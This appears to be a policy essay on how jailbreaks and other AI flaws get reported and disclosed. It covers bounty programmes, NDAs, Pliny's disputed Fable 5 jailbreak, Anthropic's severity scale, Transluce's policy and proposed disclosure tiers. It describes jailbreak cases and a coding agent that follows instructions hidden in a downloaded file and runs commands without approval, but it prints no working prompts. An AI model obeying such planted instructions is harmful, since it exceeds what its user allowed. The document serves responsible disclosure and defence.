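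A finder can also report to 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty programme that covers many companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and up to $15,000 for working out its parameters. The guardrail bounty is a small fraction of what OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak in biology. 0DIN's prices fit Piao and colleagues' finding that nearly every policy that mentions model theft treats it as a proper vulnerability.

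### The companies' reasons

Google has given several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its reward programme. It told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote Google as saying that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for content problems, because the programme's main purpose is to get security vulnerabilities and abuse issues reported quickly.

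The point about sessions is right for accounts and data, but it leaves out the people a user might hurt with the answer.

Google's point about long-term work is harder to dismiss. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and the experiments by Peng and colleagues and Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 support this. Google could fairly answer that the next class will still get through until models improve. But a developer can block newly reported jailbreaks while its researchers work on the general weakness, and it needs the reports to do so.

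Piao and colleagues found other reasons for excluding AI flaws. Meta cited problems that nobody can consistently reproduce, and OpenAI cited ones it can't fix directly. OpenAI's programmes weaken both arguments. It handles unreliable prompt injections by setting a minimum success rate, and it now pays $50,000 for a kind of jailbreak that may have no complete fix.

The number of jailbreaks is a better reason for limiting what a company pays for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. At $50,000 each, 100 of them would cost $5 million. A company can limit the cost without turning reports away by paying only the first finder, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, or by accepting reports without paying, as Anthropic does for hacking.

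Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability is another motive, though no company has given it. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. A company with that worry would have reason to leave a jailbreak report unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that it or any other company ignores reports. Ignoring a report also wouldn't protect a company very well, because the sender would still have a copy.

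### What the agreements cover

Some secrecy about these jailbreaks is easy to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks. A prompt that gets past the safeguards would help such a group until the developer blocks it. The model's answer may stay dangerous for much longer, since instructions for a weapon still work after the developer fixes the jailbreak.

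But the agreements also stop researchers from saying they found anything. The agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme covered findings and communications as well as prompts and answers. Anthropic's bounty sets no date after which participants may speak without the company's consent. A researcher who thinks a company took too long over a fix, or never made one, can't warn the public even in general terms.

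When Anthropic finds flaws in other companies' software, it gives them less control over publication than it keeps over reports about its own. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to share the details after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out. Its ordinary bug bounty, which also covers software, asks researchers to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing and sets no deadline. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but without a deadline it can postpone publication indefinitely, which goes well beyond coordination.

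The agreements are also unclear about whether researchers may tell other developers about a jailbreak. In its public policies, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared flaw to every company it affects, and promises never to restrict this. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDA for Anthropic's weapons bounty doesn't clearly allow it. If they have read the terms correctly, a researcher who submits a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may be able to warn only Anthropic.

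Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This seems sensible, because the public would learn that a model had a serious flaw and how long it lasted, and that information would help almost nobody exploit it.

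The current terms may also put off the people developers want to recruit. Reactions on the technology forum Hacker News to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were mostly critical. Users objected that participants whose entries OpenAI rejected could not appeal and would still have to keep quiet. Forum comments are a poor measure of how many experts stayed away, and the prize money presumably attracted others. But the complaint about rejected entries is reasonable, because those participants give up the right to publish and get nothing in return.

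### Who decides what counts

The developer also decides how serious a jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to play down a jailbreak's severity, since they like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers. FAR.AI has contacts at many of these companies, but Gleave says the companies dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee they will act on a finding.

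FAR.AI has its own interest in having its findings taken seriously, so neither side is a neutral judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert in a field such as biosecurity to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would be counted in published totals. Anthropic has started on common criteria by publishing a draft severity scale for hacking.

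They also ask for channels that stay open all year and cover a wide range of dangers, instead of programmes that test one product for a month or two. OpenAI had partly met this request in July by making its biology programme permanent, though it still chooses who may take part.

### Pliny's two decisions

Some researchers skip these channels. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre calls the situation "a little bit of the Wild West". He says some people post their methods on X, some tell one company about a jailbreak that may affect many, and others keep quiet because they fear a ban or prosecution.

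The best-known jailbreaker on X uses the name Pliny the Liberator. In June 2026, shortly after Fable 5's launch, Pliny claimed to have got around its restrictions and obtained useful information on subjects that included explosives and cybersecurity. Pliny posted screenshots, along with what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation. (The system prompt was the least worrying part, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway.)

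Anthropic replied through the press within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's position that the posts did not show a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems. Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but the safety classifiers remained in place. Anthropic also said a wider review had found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to really dangerous material.

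Anthropic and Pliny were partly disagreeing about what counts as a jailbreak. Persuading a model to answer a request it has refused is ordinarily called a jailbreak, even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic reserves the term for getting past its core safeguards and obtaining meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny's screenshots may well not have met that definition. Fable passes sensitive requests to the older Opus 4.8, which could explain why some answers came from another model. But only Anthropic had the records to check this, so outsiders had to choose between its account and Pliny's.

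The government suspended Fable later that week because of Amazon's report. Pliny's posts seem to have led to little beyond the public argument, which is still more of a response than Barton-Cooper got from xAI. The two companies may just handle reports differently, but anyone comparing the cases could easily conclude that posting on X works better than sending an email.

In July Pliny instead withheld a supposedly universal technique. This kept attackers from copying it, but also kept everyone else from checking whether it was universal. How much this protected people depends on whether the affected developers received the technique privately, since someone else might have discovered it in the meantime. Developers who didn't receive it could still have searched their own records for any attempts Pliny had made on hosted models.

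### Reaching every developer

A private report to one company does nothing for users of other companies' models, and reporting to every company is tedious. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has 53. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues think competition discourages AI developers from sharing reports with one another.

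Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that came out in July 2026. It first asks three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? (If so, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.)

The answers determine which other questions appear. A short report needs only six fields, but a thorough one can have up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it and send it privately, or have the tool send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. If the report names a specific model, the tool suggests recipients. By default, the tool doesn't store reports.

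CERT/CC is one of the possible recipients, and two of its staff helped write the paper on FLARE-AI. If CERT/CC told every affected developer about a jailbreak and arranged a common embargo, as it does for software flaws, a finder could report once and leave the follow-up to people used to chasing vendors. Many jailbreaks could probably count as vulnerabilities under its broad definition.

It is still uncertain whether this will work. CERT/CC can't make a developer answer, and FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to take part. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the tool with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had found, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending a working jailbreak to many organisations also creates more places it could leak from. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collections of unfixed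 flaws attract attackers. The finder can reduce this risk by sending the prompt only to the developers and giving everyone else a short description.

Some developers also have an agreement to share this kind of information with each other, brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the agreement and want members to routinely share jailbreaks and their best methods of blocking them. This would get a dangerous prompt to the companies that can block it without making it public. They also ask members to publish how much they use the agreement, because outsiders can't currently tell whether they share hundreds of jailbreaks or hardly any. The agreement can't protect the users of a developer outside the Forum unless somebody passes the warning on to that developer.

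### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to manage the whole process. It would check researchers' identities, accept reports year-round and grade them by one set of criteria, with outside specialists judging the most dangerous answers. It would then tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, researchers could publish with credit and collect a reward from a fund that developers paid into. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each developer took to fix them.

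Those last figures would be particularly useful, because finders now have to set embargoes without knowing what a developer can realistically manage.

The proposed organisation would depend on developers' money, so it might hesitate to embarrass them. It would also hold a collection of the most dangerous jailbreaks, whereas FLARE-AI avoids storing reports. Gleave's own organisation, FAR.AI, could be one of the outside specialists, so he is recommending a system that might give it work, though this is not much of a reason to reject the proposal.

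Developers may object most to telling the government at once. After the suspension of Fable 5, they may not want to join a system that sends every serious report to the same officials. But officials would receive an independent severity grade with each report, whereas in June they had to choose between Amazon's account and Anthropic's.

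## How much should be released, to whom and when, for each kind of AI flaw?

Even with a clearing house, someone would have to decide how much to release about each flaw. Two organisations wrote rules for parts of this decision in the summer of 2026. Anthropic drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks, and Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a policy on when it tells developers and the public about the flaws it finds. Rapid7's categories for software flaws cover some of the remaining cases, though none fits AI exactly.

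### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July, just after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic wanted to give developers and governments consistent terms for the risk a jailbreak poses, which they had lacked when they argued over Amazon's report. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners developing the scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws.

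The scale applies only to jailbreaks that help with hacking. Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing that other tools don't already provide |
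| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or types of attack it works on | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | The model does most of the work | The user needs a lot of skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It is public, or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

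Anthropic deliberately separates hacking skill, which matters for capability gain, from skill at using AI models, which matters for ease of weaponization. If only a specialist can reproduce a jailbreak, but the jailbroken model then writes exploits as well as an expert would, the jailbreak scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain drops if many of the outputs don't work and only an expert could tell which ones do, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

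If the capability gain is zero, the grader rates the jailbreak CJS-0 ("informational"). Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, up to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. For example, a technique that is ten times as useful to each attacker and reaches ten times as many attackers does about a hundred times the harm.

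The calculated level is a floor, which graders can raise but never lower. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it:

- A single output is alarming enough on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed flaws.

The floor stops a developer from arguing for a lower rating at the end of the process. This should reassure Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who complain that developers dispute the severity of what outsiders find. But a developer can still dispute the scores, especially the one for capability gain, because someone has to choose which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that much weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made it do. If that was right, the capability gain was close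 to zero.

Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been severe, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak with the same result today rates CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

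A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without anyone fixing it. Measuring severity this way is reasonable for judging how much one more prompt would help an attacker. It is a poor measure of how safe AI systems are in general, because a jailbreak of one company's model also looks less serious when its competitors' models have weak safeguards.

### How publishing a jailbreak changes its score

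On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability once it is public, and zero while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Posting a jailbreak therefore raises its severity score, even though the prompt and the model stay the same. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that turns off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks. If the finder had sent that prompt only to Anthropic, its total score would have been lower, and its severity level might have been too.

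A severity level that is higher for public jailbreaks accurately measures the danger today. But if a developer uses that level to decide what to fix first, a jailbreak reported privately will wait behind an identical one posted on X. Finders who notice this have a reason to post publicly. CVSS mostly avoids the problem because its base score, the number people usually quote, doesn't depend on whether exploit code exists.

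A finder deciding whether to publish a jailbreak should score it as if it were already public, because that score reflects the danger publication would create. Developers could set their priorities the same way, since somebody else may find the technique at any time.

Anthropic calls its scale an early draft, and the industry may settle on a different one. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four axes.

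### Transluce's policy

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, 27 August 2026) covers who should hear about a flaw and when, which a severity level doesn't determine. Transluce wrote it to meet AEF-1, a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish such a policy.

Transluce divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. It counts a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

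- People widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could soon do concrete harm with it, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This covers ordinary software flaws and a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with hacking or biological weapons. Most other problems are behavioural flaws. Transluce's examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors.

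Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and the public within 60 days. It will wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to publish and whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. For example, if a chatbot flatters users who are having delusions, there is little reason to wait, because publicity lets people choose a safer product and gives attackers almost no help.

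Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making weapons, especially if the model is open-weight and nobody could patch it. It may also hold back some of the attack strings it used in testing. A developer can easily block the published strings and announce a fix, but Transluce can then try the ones it kept to see whether the general weakness remains.

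Nobody can fix a universal jailbreak on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On a strict reading of the requirement that a fix exist, such a jailbreak isn't a security vulnerability, even if it is more dangerous than one that a developer could block tomorrow. Transluce would then presumably treat it as a behavioural flaw and decide case by case whether to publish it and whether to warn the developer first. It would be simpler to ask separately how dangerous a flaw is and whether anyone can fix it.

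Another exception allows Transluce to give no advance notice to a developer without a reasonable disclosure policy that includes a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. This could apply to more companies than Transluce perhaps intends, since even Anthropic's promise doesn't clearly extend to jailbreaks. The exception gives developers a reason to improve their policies, but if Transluce uses it for a serious flaw, the developer's users also lose the protection of an embargo.

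### Rapid7's categories applied to AI

Rapid7 sorts software flaws mostly by who can act on them and who already knows about them. Most of its categories have an obvious counterpart among AI flaws.

| Rapid7's category | Closest AI case | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud or hosted | Jailbreak of a hosted model | The fix is partial, and the same prompt may work on other companies' models |
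| Kinetic | Jailbreak that helps with weapons | The model's answer stays dangerous after the developer blocks the prompt |
| Patch bypass | Variant of a blocked jailbreak | Developers expect variants, so a variant doesn't show that the fix was careless |
| No responsible organisation | Flaw in an open-weight model | The developer may exist and reply, but can't update other people's copies |
| Low impact | Jailbreak that produces mild forbidden content | The same technique may also unlock something worse |

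The comparison between kinetic flaws and weapons jailbreaks is the most dangerous one to rely on. Rapid7 waits longer to publish details of kinetic flaws so that hospitals, for example, can install the patch, after which the exploit is nearly worthless. Instructions for a biological weapon remain useful even after the jailbreak is fixed. Rapid7 also eventually publishes the details if the vendor never produces a fix, which would be a terrible rule for a weapons jailbreak.

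When a flaw falls into several categories, Rapid7 applies the shortest deadline, which makes this worse. A weapons jailbreak of a hosted model is both "kinetic" and "hosted", so its deadline would be 60 days instead of 180. If criminals had begun using the jailbreak, the deadline would drop to about three days. Rapid7 publishes sooner when attackers are active so that customers can protect themselves, but the public can't protect itself from somebody else's conversation with a chatbot.

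Publishing patch bypasses quickly makes sense when a vendor has told customers they are safe and they aren't. But a finder who treated every reworked jailbreak as a bypass would have something to publish every week. The rule fits better when the *original* prompt still works after the developer has marked the report as resolved, as the researcher at Carnegie Mellon says happened with Claude. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone told that the newer model was safer would want to know that.

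When Rapid7 publishes a flaw in abandoned software, the remaining users can at least stop using the product. A company running an open-weight chatbot can do much the same, but a criminal who has downloaded the model for its dangerous answers will keep it. Rapid7's 45-day wait gives somebody time to produce a remedy or a warning, but waiting won't lead to a fix for the criminal's copy.

Rapid7's low-impact category works well for AI flaws with one adjustment. It includes flaws confined to a single installation, such as one unimportant website. A popular chatbot is also a single installation in a sense, but hundreds of millions of people may use it, so the finder should judge a flaw by the harm it could do and ignore the number of installations. Rapid7 may also publish a low-impact flaw later if somebody combines it with another to do serious damage, but for a jailbreak, that discovery would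 be a reason to stop publishing.

### Four tests

Rapid7's categories, Anthropic's scale and Transluce's policy all depend on some of the same facts. A finder can make most of the decision by answering four questions.

**How much harm could the flaw enable?** Anthropic's criteria of capability gain and breadth are a good start, and there is no obvious reason to limit them to hacking. The finder should also consider whether anyone could undo the harm. A user can replace a stolen password, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon.

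**Does a fix exist?** A fix here means anything that would block the reported attack and a good share of its variants within a couple of months. Developers can't always be trusted to say whether one exists, but their claims can be compared with what their competitors have achieved. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking each into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already runs, so a company that falls short of it can hardly claim that nobody knows how to do better.

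Who can act on a warning depends on the flaw. It may be the developer alone, the deployers and users of a product, or nobody. People who can't act on a warning gain little from the details.

Withholding a working exploit or jailbreak prompt achieves less if it is already in general circulation, but possession by a few criminals doesn't count as that. Somebody probably had a BlueKeep exploit in May 2019, yet the attackers who used it to install coin miners still seem to have waited until Metasploit released one in September. Finders should also be careful about announcing that an old public jailbreak works on a new model, because the announcement may send people back to a prompt they had assumed was useless.

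### A table of disclosure tiers

The tiers in the table combine these rules with the evidence on patches, jailbreaks and injections. No organisation has adopted them. They use the six levels of release, from a bare notice to a generator of new attacks, with separate decisions and dates for the warning and the working artifact.

| Answers to the four tests | Who gets the working artifact, and when | What the public gets, and when |
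| --- | --- | --- |
| Grave harm; partial fix; only developers can act; not circulating | Every affected developer on the first day | A notice, after the fix or after 60 days without one |
| Moderate harm; partial fix; only developers can act; not circulating | Every affected developer on the first day, and vetted researchers after the fix | The class of flaw and a redacted transcript, after the fix or after 60 days |
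| Serious harm; good fix; users must install it; not circulating | The vendor on the first day, makers of detection products shortly before the fix, and everyone 30 days after it | The class, affected versions and safe settings, on the day of the fix |
| Serious harm; no fix from the vendor; deployers can limit the damage; not circulating | The vendor on the first day, and deployers who need it for testing | The class and safe settings, when the vendor refuses to act or after 60 days |
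| Grave harm; no fix for downloaded copies; only some hosts can act; not circulating | The developer and companies that run the model for others, on the first day | A notice, once the hosts have had up to 60 days |
| Serious harm; attackers already use the flaw | Anyone who can block it or build detections, at once | The class and any protective steps, within about three days |
| Little harm, whatever the other answers | Anyone, at once | Everything, at once, with a copy to the developer |

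If a flaw fits two rows, the finder should use the earlier date for the warning and the more cautious rule for the artifact. Rapid7's "shorter deadline" rule makes both come out earlier, which is why it works so badly in weapons cases.

A generator should be withheld from everyone in every row except the last, because blocking one of the attacks it produces doesn't stop the rest. Developers and maintainers of testing tools may have good reasons to ask for one privately.

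The 60 days come from Rapid7 and Transluce, and the three days from Rapid7's rule for active attacks. The 30 days are roughly how long organisations in the Cyentia Institute's data took to patch half of their machines. These are conventions, and a finder who knows how long a particular fix takes should use that instead. Separating grave from moderate harm also takes judgement. A sensible default is to treat anything that could plausibly kill many people as grave, even if success is unlikely.

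### Jailbreaks of hosted models

The first row applies, for example, when a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a hosted model to give real help with a biological weapon. On the first day, the researcher sends the developer the prompt, the exact model version and the success rate. The researcher can leave out the model's full answers, because the developer can reproduce them and every extra copy could leak.

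The prompt may also work on other companies' models. Trying it on all of them would produce more dangerous text and probably break several companies' terms of service, so it is better to send it to the other developers untested. Transluce's policy similarly requires only a reasonable belief that a flaw may transfer.

After the developer blocks the prompt, the public gets a notice that names the model, the kind of danger and the dates of the report and the fix. The prompt stays private because attackers could still build variants from it. If 60 days pass without a fix, the researcher publishes a notice anyway but leaves out the type of technique. That notice tells attackers which model to try, but FAR.AI's leaderboard gives them similar information, and customers and governments have an interest in knowing which models are easy to break.

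A researcher in this position might also contact the government before the 60 days are up, though this is a serious step. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the Commerce Department's order over Fable 5 as unprecedented. For a jailbreak that could help kill people, a blunt response may be better than none. But the researcher can't control what officials do with a report, so it should include a second expert's opinion of the severity and a clear account of what the jailbreak did *not* achieve.

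Researchers who have signed a developer's non-disclosure agreement can't follow this row's advice, because they have given up the right to publish even the notice. Researchers who are asked to sign one should first try to negotiate an exception for the notice.

The decision is much easier for a mild content jailbreak. If a prompt gets a chatbot to swear or write a crude poem about a politician, the finder can post it and send the developer a link, because hardly anyone will suffer even if the developer never fixes it. The finder does have to check that the same technique doesn't also produce harmful output, since readers can swap the poem for something else. If the finder can't tell, asking the developer and waiting a few days is little trouble.

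Flaws also shouldn't count as mild just because they don't involve hacking or weapons. Transluce classes the grooming of minors as a behavioural flaw, and it is a serious one. When a model behaves that way towards ordinary users, the public needs to be warned about the product quickly, with enough evidence to make the warning credible, but doesn't need a script for reproducing the conversation.

### An injection path in an installed coding agent

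Suppose a coding agent on a developer's computer reads a file from the internet, follows instructions hidden in it and runs a command without the user's approval. The vendor can add an approval step, but users then have to install the new version. Rapid7's default policy is nearly right for this kind of flaw.

The vendor gets everything on the first day and has up to 60 days to fix the flaw. When the fix comes out, the public learns which versions are affected, how the attack gets in, and which setting would block it for anyone who can't update yet. The harmless test can wait, since it would reveal the attack's wording and most users can tell from the version number whether they are vulnerable.

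The working injection comes out 30 days later, in a tool such as garak or, if it lets an attacker run code, as a Metasploit module. Rapid7 would normally publish the details within a day. JetBrains called such simultaneous release unethical, and Synack's *Rapid7 vs JetBrains* reports that JetBrains pointed to three unnamed customers whom attackers had allegedly exploited because of Rapid7's publication. Outsiders can't check those cases, and some attackers would have worked out the exploit from the fix anyway. Still, the 30-day delay does defenders little harm when they already have the version number and the safe setting.

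The finder can shorten the wait before publishing if the agent updates itself, as Claude Code does, or if somebody starts exploiting the flaw. The wait should probably be longer for a product that customers build into their own software, because they must then update, test and release that software.

If the vendor refuses to add an approval step because it would annoy customers, the next row of the table applies. Deployers should then hear how the attack gets in and what they can switch off. Those who want to test their own agents can ask for the injection, and the finder can post a general description for everyone else.

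### A dangerous flaw in an open-weight model

For open-weight models, the harm test should compare a jailbreak with retraining, because anyone with the files can retrain the model to stop refusing. A jailbreak matters only if it gives people something they couldn't easily get that way. In August 2025, OpenAI measured how far such retraining could go in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. It trained gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using web browsing for the biology tasks and practice on hacking challenges. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

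No jailbreak of a model like that would have given an expert much. But open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and a prompt also helps people who couldn't retrain a model themselves. So an open-weight jailbreak can still be harmful even if skilled attackers don't need it.

Suppose a prompt gets a strong open-weight model to give dangerous help that few people could obtain otherwise. The developer should receive the prompt, because it can train the next model to resist the attack. Companies that run the model on their own servers and rent out access should receive it too, because they can block the prompt for their customers, as the developer of a hosted model can. The public should get a notice, but the working prompt should stay private indefinitely. This matches Transluce's exception for hazardous details.

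The prompt will probably leak or be rediscovered, and keeping it secret will then do very little good. Delay is still useful because it gives the hosts time to act and governments some time to prepare for the harm itself. Most of the important decisions about a flaw like this come before the model's release, when the developer can still choose not to publish the files.

An injection flaw in the same model needs different treatment. It puts deployers at risk, such as a bank whose customer-service agent can look up accounts, and the finder can't identify all of them. Most of them will learn of the flaw only from a public description of the attack and the permissions to remove.

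### A vendor that doesn't answer

If a vendor doesn't respond to a report, that should affect when the finder warns the public and whom else the finder tells. It shouldn't automatically affect how much of the attack becomes public, because a jailbreak that elicits weapons instructions is no safer to publish when the vendor has ignored the report.

The finder should first make sure that the vendor is silent. The report may have gone to the wrong address, and an automatic reply doesn't show that anybody has read it. After about 15 days, the finder can try another address and bring in CERT/CC, as Rapid7 does with software. Other companies that host or resell the model are also worth contacting, because some may be able to block the attack without the developer's help.

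After 60 days, the finder publishes as much detail as the table allows for that kind of flaw, along with the dates of the unanswered messages. The dates put some pressure on the vendor without helping attackers. Cline acted within an hour of the researcher publishing. A short notice with advice on permissions might well have had the same effect.

The vendor might also do nothing. For a moderate flaw, the finder could then wait another 30 days and consider publishing the working prompt. The break-even calculation gives some support for this, since publication is most likely to reduce harm when the vendor would otherwise never act. But the finder needs some reason to think that this vendor would act after publication, and the DeepSeek case is discouraging because the jailbreak was already public and still worked on the next model. For a grave flaw, the finder should report it to the government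 and keep the prompt private.

### Insiders, replication and stalling

Any scheme that withholds prompts will favour people with connections. A researcher at a large company or a well-known non-profit can get on a list of vetted recipients much more easily than a student in Lagos, even if the student is better at finding flaws. People with connections also have more influence over the rules, as Anthropic is writing its severity scale with some of the world's largest companies. Rapid7's argument for free tools partly addresses this sort of inequality and deserves some weight.

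For grave flaws, unequal access is worth accepting, but the list of recipients should be short. A famous laboratory that can't block a weapons jailbreak needs it no more than a student does. For moderate flaws, whoever holds the prompts could publish the conditions for access, accept people based on their earlier reports rather than their employer, and give reasons for refusals. Small AI developers should receive any jailbreak that affects their models, whether or not they belong to an industry body. Everyone should get the public notice at the same time, so that nobody can profit from hearing it early.

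Connections also help less than outsiders might think, since developers dispute even FAR.AI's findings. A public date for the notice would give the student and FAR.AI the same leverage.

The objection about replication is harder to answer, because some of the loss is unavoidable. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the methods and per-model results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Readers can still compare 54 models on how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. But readers can't check whether Gray Swan's graders counted useless answers as dangerous, a kind of error that has affected other benchmarks.

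Transluce offers a better compromise for less dangerous flaws. It tries to release representative examples that others can reproduce, and holds back only some of the attacks. For grave flaws, an independent team could repeat the test before the developer changes the model. The finder could also publish a hash of the prompt with the notice. Anyone who later received the prompt could check it against the hash to confirm that the finder hadn't altered it. Attackers couldn't work out the prompt from the hash alone, provided that the prompt is too long to guess.

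Vendors could also use the tiers to stall, by asking for repeated extensions or claiming that a partial fix is nearly ready, so the date of the notice shouldn't depend on their consent. A finder can grant an extension if the vendor shows real progress, but 30 days is long enough, and the notice should mention the extension.

A vendor that doesn't care about its reputation can still ignore a notice. Publishing the prompt would probably make some of these vendors respond faster, so withholding it will leave a few flaws open longer. That delay is easiest to justify for the gravest flaws, where one successful attack could do more harm than all the delays combined, and hardest to justify for moderate flaws in products that many people rely on. Better figures on how quickly developers respond to notices would show how long the delays are, but hardly anyone currently publishes the dates.
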